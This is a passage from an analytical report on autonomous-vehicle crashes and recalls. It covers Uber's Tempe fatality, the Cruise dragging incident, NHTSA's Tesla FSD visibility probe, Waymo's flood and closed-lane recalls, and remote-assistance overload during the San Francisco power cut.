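| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 3 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary | 3 to 4 m/s² |
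| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | 4 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 7 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 9 m/s² |

The last column is a rough calculation of *v*² ÷ 2*d*, where *v* is the car's speed and *d* its distance from the point of impact. It ignores the time the brakes take to respond.

At a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s, the woman would have moved about four metres towards the car's lane in the first three seconds after detection. The sensors recorded this movement, but no label lasted long enough for the software to recognise it as a crossing. When a label did last for two readings, the software assigned her the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel parallel to the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it classed her as a stationary object and planned to steer to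 the right, the direction in which she was walking.

The changing labels were model errors, because the radar and lidar readings were good enough to show that something was there and moving. Ignoring the history was a design choice, and so was never assigning pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could still have used the woman's speed and direction to predict that she would cross if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, but it never did.

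### Why the Uber car did not brake

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could not stop in time without braking harder than the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed its software. In such cases, which Uber classed as emergencies, the software suppressed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber intended the delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms, but the car did not warn the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the software still could not avoid a collision within its limits. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so with 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

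Besides delaying braking by one second, Uber capped its rate of increase at 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking. Without the delay but with the same cap, the car would still have hit the woman at roughly 30 mph. Ordinary braking begun four seconds before impact would have stopped it.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could have acted as a backup. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the Volvo's brakes had no way to prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and lowered the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. In a physical test, Thatcham Research, a British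 organisation, drove a standard XC90 towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

### Why the safety operator did not act

The safety operator was the only remaining safeguard, but she looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only afterwards. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time.

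The operator had been looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap of the same route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds at once on this stretch of road, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel more than half a kilometre. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB describes her inattention as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. She also deliberately broke Uber's rules by streaming a programme for the whole trip, so complacency is probably not the full explanation. But complacency is a problem for any company that relies on safety operators, because their attention tends to decline as the software improves.

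Uber had made operator inattention more likely and harder to detect. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, even though their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy.

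The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It cited Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

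The NTSB included the software's mistakes in its findings but not in its statement of probable cause. It reasoned that an experimental system will make errors, so the people testing it need other protections that work. A vehicle with no operator on board would have to meet a stricter standard.

### San Francisco: two collisions and a pull-over

The Cruise taxi had nobody on board. At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, it was driving through a junction beside a human-driven Nissan when a woman crossed ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of the taxi, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the taxi's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

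Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. It filed both reports with a California regulator, with parts of Exponent's redacted (Cruise, 2024). The table combines Exponent's timings with the merged timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). Time zero is when the taxi hit the woman.

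| Time | Event | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 s | The woman crosses the taxi's lane while it speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph | Design |
| −4.8 s | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them | Design |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | None in the taxi |
| −2.0 s | The taxi's software loses steady track of her | Model |
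| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | None in the taxi |
| −0.25 s | The software sends its first braking command | Model and design |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, but the software registers a side collision | Sensor and model |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops with her underneath | None |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over | Data and design |
| 8.8 s | It stops again, having dragged her about 6 metres | Model |

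The taxi sped up because its software predicted, correctly, that the woman would be out of its lane before it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Slowing down would also have given the taxi more time when she came back into its lane.

Exponent calculated that braking could have prevented the taxi's collision with the woman if the software had sent the command when she landed, 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. The software sent it half a second later, after the taxi had covered about 4.4 of the 6.5 metres between them. Exponent's summary suggests that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last chance to brake in time.

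Exponent also argues that a human driver would probably have hit her, since people take at least 1.1 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. That is persuasive if the driver reacts only when she lands, but one who had already slowed down after seeing a pedestrian stranded in the next lane might have stopped in time.

### How pulling over caused further injury

After a serious collision, the taxi's software was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there. After a less severe one, it was supposed to move to the outermost lane and reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. Pulling over lowers the chance that another car will hit the taxi, but it is safe only if nobody is underneath or directly in front of it.

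The software chose between these responses partly based on which side of the taxi had been hit. Just before impact, the taxi's body hid all of the woman from the lidar sensors except her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi, classed the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over.

An error in the map data then made the taxi move unnecessarily. It was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. The taxi set off again 0.05 seconds after stopping. It had requested remote assistance, but Cruise had not programmed it to wait for an answer, and it was already pulling over by the time a remote worker connected.

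The woman's legs were visible in a side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not identify or track them. Her body held the taxi back and made a wheel spin. The software treated this as a problem with the vehicle and stopped the taxi, which ended the dragging after 6 metres. The pull-over could have continued for up to 30 metres.

Exponent found no broken hardware and no software faults. It appears to have used "fault" to mean a departure from the intended design. In ISO 21448 terms, most of the cascade came from functional insufficiencies, and the Nissan's collision was the triggering condition. An engineer using STPA might have found the pull-over hazard by asking when a command to move would be dangerous.

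### Cruise's response and the recall

By 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer had worked out from the taxi's data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it, and had told colleagues. Engineering and safety staff asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise showed or tried to show regulators the full video, but connection problems interrupted several showings, and Cruise didn't mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

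In November, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles. The new version was designed so that a vehicle would remain stationary after a collision of this kind instead of pulling over, and Cruise said the update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The update addressed the cause of the dragging, but not the acceleration towards the crosswalk or the loss of tracking that preceded the first impact.

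Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and mistakes of judgement, but no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report omits General Motors' internal discussions. Exponent relied on data from Cruise. The NTSB also depended on Uber for much of its data, but it could compare the car's recorded movements with Volvo's separate recorders and had no client to satisfy, so its account deserves somewhat more confidence.

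### Whether better sensors would have prevented the harm

A better sensor alone would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash. The car detected the woman when gentle braking could still have stopped it. A sharper image might have helped the software classify her as a pedestrian, but detecting her sooner would have helped little if the classification had kept changing. Uber later simulated the crash with revised software that kept an object's history when its classification changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the simulation, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it already knew about, but the result fits the NTSB's explanation.

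Better sensors probably would not have prevented the taxi's first impact in San Francisco either. The taxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute, and one of its cameras recorded the Nissan hitting her. A better sensor might have kept track of her as she fell, but the software had no way to predict that a collision between two other road users could push one of them into the taxi's path.

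The dragging is the strongest case for better sensing. If the lidar had covered the area close to the bumper, the software might have placed the woman in front of the taxi and made an emergency stop. A sensor underneath could also have prevented the dragging if Cruise had programmed the taxi to stay still when it detected her. But Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that no extra sensor was necessary, because the side camera already showed her legs. Even without better recognition software, the taxi might not have dragged her if it had waited for a remote worker to look at the images.

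The label also mattered more in Tempe, where each new label changed the predicted path, than in San Francisco. After a collision, the San Francisco taxi's software treated any object other than a motor vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so losing the label "pedestrian" did not affect the taxi's response. The harmful error there was in the pedestrian's location. Training a network to recognise people better would therefore have helped more in Tempe.

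### From one crash to a rate

One well-recorded crash can be enough to show how a system fails. Uber's software ignored an object's history whenever it reclassified the object, so every car running that software had the same weakness. Claims about what would have happened under different conditions are less certain, because they rely on simulations and assumptions about how people react.

Hindsight bias can also distort judgements about what a company should have foreseen. Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, warns that people who know the outcome overestimate what others could have predicted. This caution is reasonable for the Cruise crash, which some staff called an "insane hypothetical" but Koopman considers foreseeable. It is a weaker defence for Uber, which was already training its operators to expect people crossing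 away from crosswalks.

A single crash is weak evidence of how often such crashes happen. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. One fatal crash in 50,000 trips is compatible with a true rate from about one in 9,000 to one in two million. That range assumes that the software and traffic stayed the same, and choosing this route because somebody died there makes the rate look higher than it was. Cruise's figure of one injured pedestrian in more than five million miles is just as imprecise.

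To find out how often the mechanism occurred, engineers would have to search the fleet's logs for people whose labels kept changing as they crossed, including those the car did not hit. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, so the logs probably contained many such encounters before March 2018.

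## Defect investigations and recalls: low visibility, flooded roads and closed lanes

Engineers normally need the manufacturer's permission to search a fleet's logs for near misses, but the road-safety regulator NHTSA can demand the records. When its investigators suspect a safety defect, they open a preliminary evaluation, which they may upgrade to an engineering analysis before the agency decides whether to seek a recall. Manufacturers must also recall vehicles on their own initiative once they conclude that a safety defect exists. Recalled driverless cars seldom need to visit a garage, because the company can send them new software or restrict where they drive.

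### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it constantly, which makes it a Level 2 system. It senses the road with cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software that was supposed to detect when the cameras' view was too poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes how Tesla's FSD software performed in nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or it alerted the driver only immediately before impact. The agency opened the case in October 2024 because of four crashes, and at that time it covered about 2.4 million cars. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions,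 and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026, but it has not concluded that the cars have a defect.

In these crashes, glare or dust pushed the cameras beyond their physical limits, which is a sensor fault, and the software that should have detected the problem did not. Laboratory work on sensor monitoring makes the software failure less surprising, since a detector that misses an object in a poor image often gives no indication of uncertainty.

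The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. An update could affect a crash without preventing it, for example by sounding an alert half a second earlier.

### Why the driver needs an early warning

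A warning just before impact is nearly useless to a driver. Suppose a car enters fog at 30 m/s (67 mph), the driver can see 80 metres ahead, and another car has stopped in the lane. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking, then needs another 64 metres to stop at 7 m/s², for a total of 109 metres. Even a driver who is watching the road therefore hits the stationary car at about 20 m/s.

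At 22 m/s the same driver would need only 68 metres and would stop in time. To be useful, a warning must therefore be about the fog and come early enough for the driver to slow down before an obstacle appears. A warning about the stopped car would come too late, however reliably the software detected it.

Drivers who see fog still can't tell how much of the road the cameras are recording. A driver wearing sunglasses might clearly see a lorry that glare has hidden from the camera, and would have no reason to suspect that the software had lost track of it. NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had met conditions it could not handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

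In 2024 Tesla also made its warning less conspicuous by changing the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA asked why, and what testing Tesla had done to see whether drivers would notice the new version. Tesla may have made the change partly because of false alarms. In the same letter, the agency asked about every change Tesla had made since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes made the software miss more real cases.

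Tesla's publicity was unlikely to make drivers more careful. NHTSA quoted examples including a Tesla post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, claiming that it "can operate in all conditions". Musk also answered "yes", depending on the surrounding traffic, when a user asked about texting at the wheel. Tesla does state in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA asked the company whether each claim was accurate and whether it implied more capability than the system has.

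A person is in charge of a car using FSD throughout, unlike in a driverless taxi. The crashes are still relevant to driverless vehicles because a robotaxi in the same fog would have no driver to warn. Its software would have to detect the problem and slow the car, and that detection failed in these crashes.

### Cameras alone or with radar and lidar

The crashes have added to a long-running dispute over whether cameras are enough without radar. Supporters of radar argue that it works through fog and dust and directly measures the distance and speed of a vehicle ahead. In these crashes, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or failed to detect it. Tesla gave NHTSA several documents, including one called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone, and has asked for the emails, test records and safety assessments behind it.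 The title alone is not evidence of what Tesla's engineers measured.

Disagreement between sensors can warn a car's software of a possible error. If the radar registers a vehicle and the camera registers an empty road, a cautious planner can slow the car without determining which is right. A car with only cameras lacks this warning when all of them face the same low sun. Musk has argued that radar and lidar make a car less safe, because its software must decide which sensor to rely on when they disagree. This is a real difficulty, since radar can produce ghost vehicles and one faulty sensor can contaminate the merged data.

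Tesla prefers to improve the cameras' data. In April 2025 it said that "direct photon counting" eliminated the effect of glare. Working from raw brightness readings could plausibly preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards in very bright or very dark areas. It could not restore detail to a saturated pixel, and it would do little about dust, which stops light from reaching the camera. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation almost a year later, the agency still did not know which cars had the feature.

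Lidar would not solve the problem either, because it also loses range in fog. Nine crashes cannot show whether cars with radar would have had fewer, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far FSD has driven in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked Tesla for some of the missing data, including the distance at which the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The request covers the sensing strategies Tesla used from 2020 to 2026, including the change from radar to cameras alone, so the answers could allow a comparison of the two. They were due on 12 August 2026.

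### A flood that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater and drove into it, so better sensors would not have prevented the failure. In its report to NHTSA for recall 26E026, Waymo described the defect as affecting its cars on faster roads, where they "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that they may be unable to cross. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system.

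Slowing was a reasonable start. With gentle braking of 3 m/s², a car needs about 53 metres to stop from 40 mph but less than 8 from 15 mph, so a slower car can take more readings of the water and still stop short of it. Eventually, though, the planner has to choose whether to stop while the depth is still uncertain. Since deep water does far more harm than a needless stop, the car should stop even when deep water is unlikely. If it stopped only when deep water was more likely than not, it would drive into many floods.

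Nobody outside Waymo knows what rule its planner used. The Next Web attributed the accident to a decision system with no "hard-stop condition" for water. That fits the description, but Waymo left the "cause" field of its report blank. The defect may have been confined to fast roads because stopping on one risks a collision from behind, although Waymo did not give this reason.

### Restricting where and when the fleet drives

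As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, but did not change how the planner responded to water. The company applied the restriction on the day of the accident, four days before its Safety Board decided on a recall. New driving software would have taken longer, because engineers have to write it and test it for new faults.

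The weakness of this kind of remedy is clear from a simple product:

floods entered = floods encountered × chance of entering each one

A restriction reduces only the first factor, the number of floods the fleet encounters. Suppose that a fleet would encounter 100 floods a year and drive into half of them. If a restriction prevents 90 of those encounters, the number of floods entered falls from 50 to 5, but a car that reaches a flood still has a 50% chance of driving into it.

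A month later, a Waymo car did reach floodwater during the Atlanta storm of 20 May, before the weather service had issued an alert. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis' weather challenges prompt service pause in four cities*, cites local reports that the empty car was stuck for about an hour. Waymo then widened its restriction from roads to whole cities. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that it stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, while San Antonio had been without cars since late April.

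Stopping service in a city is the safest form of the remedy and also the most expensive. Restrictions also slow down learning, because cars that stay away from floods produce no evidence about whether they would now stop at one. A company has to get that evidence on a test track or in simulation before it lifts the limits. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it marked the remedy as "not supplied" and told Waymo to file an amended report.

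### Closed freeway lanes in Phoenix and the Bay Area

The same spring, Waymo's cars entered freeway lanes that road crews had closed. On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did so. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. One Bay Area passenger, Elliot Slade, told The Washington Times that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* puts the total at 13 entries and counts the recall that followed as Waymo's sixth.

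Waymo told NHTSA that its cars failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or both. The first fault requires better perception, so that the car recognises cones as a barrier, while the second requires a planner that ranks the dangers differently, because the car may recognise the cones but cross the line anyway, perhaps to keep clear of a merging lorry.

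In Phoenix, Waymo described only a recognition failure. But it noted that crews had planned the closures in advance, so an accurate roadworks feed could have kept the cars off the ramps even if they could not read the signs. The Phoenix entries may have involved a data fault as well as a model error. In the Bay Area, Waymo cited both causes but did not say how many of the seven cars each affected.

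A Waymo committee had already restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events, until the company made some operational changes. Waymo imposed new restrictions on 19 May. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the company suspended freeway rides nationwide two days later. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles under recall number 26E035. According to SelfDrivingCars360's *Waymo restricts freeway rides after robotaxis enter work zones*, the company described the problem as "an area of improvement" and pointed out that it had limited freeway driving voluntarily.

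Unlike the interim flood remedy, the June remedy changed how the cars drive. The new software was meant to recognise freeway construction zones more reliably, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its information on planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It began the update on 16 June, allowed its cars back on freeways from 25 June, and finished updating the fleet on 29 June.

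Having cars slow down inside a work zone implies that some would still enter. This is a sensible precaution because the danger to road workers rises steeply with speed, but it works only if the car detects that it may be in one.

### More entries and California's ban

Vehicles kept entering closed lanes. Rivers, who read the November recall documents, reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That is 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from the first Phoenix entry to the last one in the Bay Area.

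The counts show that the June software had not solved the problem, but not how much, if at all, it reduced the risk. Waymo's fleet was growing, and the company had restricted freeway driving during part of the earlier period, so its cars may have passed many more closures in the autumn. The new software might have halved the chance of entering a closed lane while the number of closures the cars met doubled. Nobody outside Waymo can tell without that number.

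The order of events in November is slightly uncertain. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, while Rivers's account points to 9 November. Around the same time, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind highway patrol officers holding back traffic. It tried to overtake them and briefly used the shoulder before police blocked that too.

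California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's permit, banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers and equipment in them. The DMV noted that the latest incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective action that followed the May construction-zone entries. It will lift the ban when Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

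Waymo replied that the Route 101 entries had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere while it evaluated its performance. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five affected areas as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

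The absence of injuries is only weak evidence of safety. If one entry in 50 caused an injury, there would still be about a 62 per cent chance of seeing none in 24 entries. The DMV can restrict a permit because of a hazard, so it did not need to wait for an injury. NHTSA has no such permit to restrict, because American law does not require federal approval before a company puts driverless cars of this kind on the road.

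### The two November recalls

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The one for closed freeway lanes, number 26E086, includes the sixth generation of its driving system, while the June recall had covered only the fifth. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo said the entries into closed lanes arose in "unusual circumstances" and that it was still working on a remedy. Lane closures are a routine part of freeway driving, though the circumstances may well be unusual per mile driven. At the end of November there was still no software fix, so Waymo kept its cars away from the conditions they handled badly, as it had in the first weeks after the San Antonio flood.

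According to Rivers's account of the recall documents, the other recall concerns cars that did not stay stopped for police officers' hand signals. It followed a collision at a junction, where a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. Waymo had finished updating the fleet by 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

This is similar to the hypothetical case in which a lorry hides a police officer at a green light and the car must remember the officer's instruction. Waymo has not published the details, but the likely error resembles Uber's in Tempe, where the software discarded what it had learned about the woman each time it reclassified her. However, a car that remembers instructions indefinitely will block the junction if an officer signals it to stop and then leaves for good.

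### What recall filings reveal and leave out

A recall filing is valuable because the manufacturer has acknowledged the defect. Waymo told a federal agency that its cars had driven past closure signs, and gave dates and the number of cars. An outside critic could only have inferred this. The filings also show when the company learned of the problem and what it changed, often before the public heard about it.

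| Problem | Change to the fleet | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with gates and chains | New software from 7 November 2024 | 12 May 2025 |
| Setting off again before a school bus turned off its red lights | New software before the filing | 10 December 2025 |
| Flooded roads | Restrictions from 20 April 2026 | May 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | Restrictions from May, new software from 16 June 2026 | June 2026 |
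| Police hand signals | New software by 6 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes again | Freeway driving halted in November 2026, software fix still in development | 19 November 2026 |

The gap between repair and recall was longest for the defect involving gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers software that Waymo had begun to replace six months before the recall. Quick repairs are good for safety, but other manufacturers could not learn during those six months from a defect that their own cars might share.

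A filed remedy may also not fix the defect. The clearest example besides the closed lanes is the school-bus defect, which Waymo described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). All the affected cars had received new software by the time of the filing. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software worked, because cars had continued to pass stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

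Filings don't include the source code or its thresholds, so an outside engineer can't check whether a remedy addresses the cause. Waymo's reports on flooded roads and closed lanes leave the section for the cause blank. The description of the defect gives some idea of the cause, but only as possibilities joined by "and/or".

They also leave out exposure, meaning how many lane closures the cars encountered. If Waymo's cars encountered 1,100 during those 40 days in the autumn, they entered 1 per cent of them, which would be alarming. If they encountered 110,000, they entered 0.01 per cent, and human drivers might do no better. Waymo says that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than people do, but an overall crash rate does not measure how they handle lane closures.

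Some events never reach the regulator. Crash-reporting rules may not apply when a car drives through an empty closed lane without hitting anything, and the company will count the event only if its monitoring detects it or a passenger notices it. Crashes can also be missed. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes that Tesla may have under-reported low-visibility crashes as a result. Of the nine known cases, seven came from mandatory crash reports or the press and two from Tesla.

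The number of recalls is a poor way to compare companies. Waymo owns all its driverless cars, records what they do and can restrict them within a day, which makes it easier to find defects and admit them. A company with the same software that searched its logs less thoroughly would file fewer recalls.

In each of its 2026 reports on floods and closed lanes, Waymo estimated that 100 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the defect. The share is often far smaller in a recall for a cracked bolt, because only some of the bolts are bad. Cars with the same software that reach the same cones on the same night are likely to make the same mistake, as seven did on 18 May.

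## Fleet-wide stops and the limits of remote assistance

Cars that run the same software tend to need help at the same time. If a power cut causes one robotaxi to request help at a junction, it will probably cause others to do the same, and their requests all go to a remote team staffed for an ordinary day. This happened to Waymo across much of San Francisco in December 2025.

### What happens when a vehicle asks for help

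Suppose a fallen tree blocks the water van's lane. The van detects a gap on the other side of the road but can't determine whether crossing the centre line is allowed, so it sends a request for help. An available remote worker accepts the request and typically sees live camera images, the objects the software detected, and a question. The worker might answer yes or no, report that the road is closed, or draw a path around the tree. The van compares the advice with its latest sensor readings, then follows it, waits or rejects it.

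Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff over their vehicles. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey questioned seven American companies about remote assistance. Staff at the driverless lorry company Aurora can only give information or advice, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey).

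The remote assistance tasks in Waymo's letter to the senator range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. In one example, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. This is close to remote driving, but as of February 2026 staff had used the tool only in training.

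While a Waymo car waits for an answer from remote assistance, its software keeps making decisions. The company says that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone replies, and that a car that loses its connection can still drive to a suitable place to pull over. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

The law professor Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, is less sure that waiting cars behave this way. If a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he writes, it arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4, because it depends on a person to get out of trouble.

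Remote workers can also make mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo's cars can reject an unsafe path suggested by a worker, but they are less protected against wrong information. If the car requested help because its software was uncertain about the bus, it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

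### Delay, attention and workload

Most published delay figures are for one-way signal travel. Senator Markey's office collected averages ranging from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 at Motional. Motional's return signal took only 80 milliseconds. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

Signal delay matters a great deal in remote driving. The senator's office cites a 2019 simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues, in which a delay of about 300 milliseconds made people drive worse. But the office acknowledges that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. It criticises Waymo for employing staff in the Philippines, whose signals take 100 milliseconds longer each way than those of American staff. This difference probably matters little, since the average answer takes seconds.

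A queue can add far more delay than the network does. Waymo says the average time from request to answer, including the agent's review of the scene, is "a matter of seconds", but that average could include a few very long waits. If 999 requests took five seconds each and one took 40 minutes, the average would be 7.4 seconds.

When vehicles ask for help only when they need it, remote staff don't have to watch for rare problems, which people do badly. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watching a clock hand for occasional irregular jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. But a remote worker who joins a scene halfway through may not know what happened a minute earlier, such as a police officer waving traffic back before walking out of view. The worker has to understand the scene in seconds, then do the same for another car.

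Companies take precautions against tiredness. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks away from their desks, and the company restricts personal devices and irrelevant conversation. May Mobility asks its staff before every shift whether they are rested and sober. These measures are sensible, but they do not show how many more errors staff make late in a shift or during a surge of requests.

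### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car could also send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars.

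Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests for confirmation. Staff fell behind, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to park and returned them to their depots in waves. It attributes most of the gridlock to the outage and the number of dark signals.

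According to the city's account at a public hearing on 2 March 2026, summarised by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders moved at least two cars. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut.

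Both accounts can be true, because the company counted successful crossings and the city counted stalls. The city's figure of 1,500 may count some cars more than once, since 1,500 separate cars would have been about half of Waymo's national fleet, which had about 3,000 cars in six cities two months later. The company's figure of 7,000 successful crossings is much less reassuring if every stall happened at a dark signal, because there would then have been roughly one stall for every five successful crossings.

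At the hearing, Waymo apologised and said the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, so emergency crews who wanted a car moved had to wait too. City officials said Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case. Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had per car, or when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

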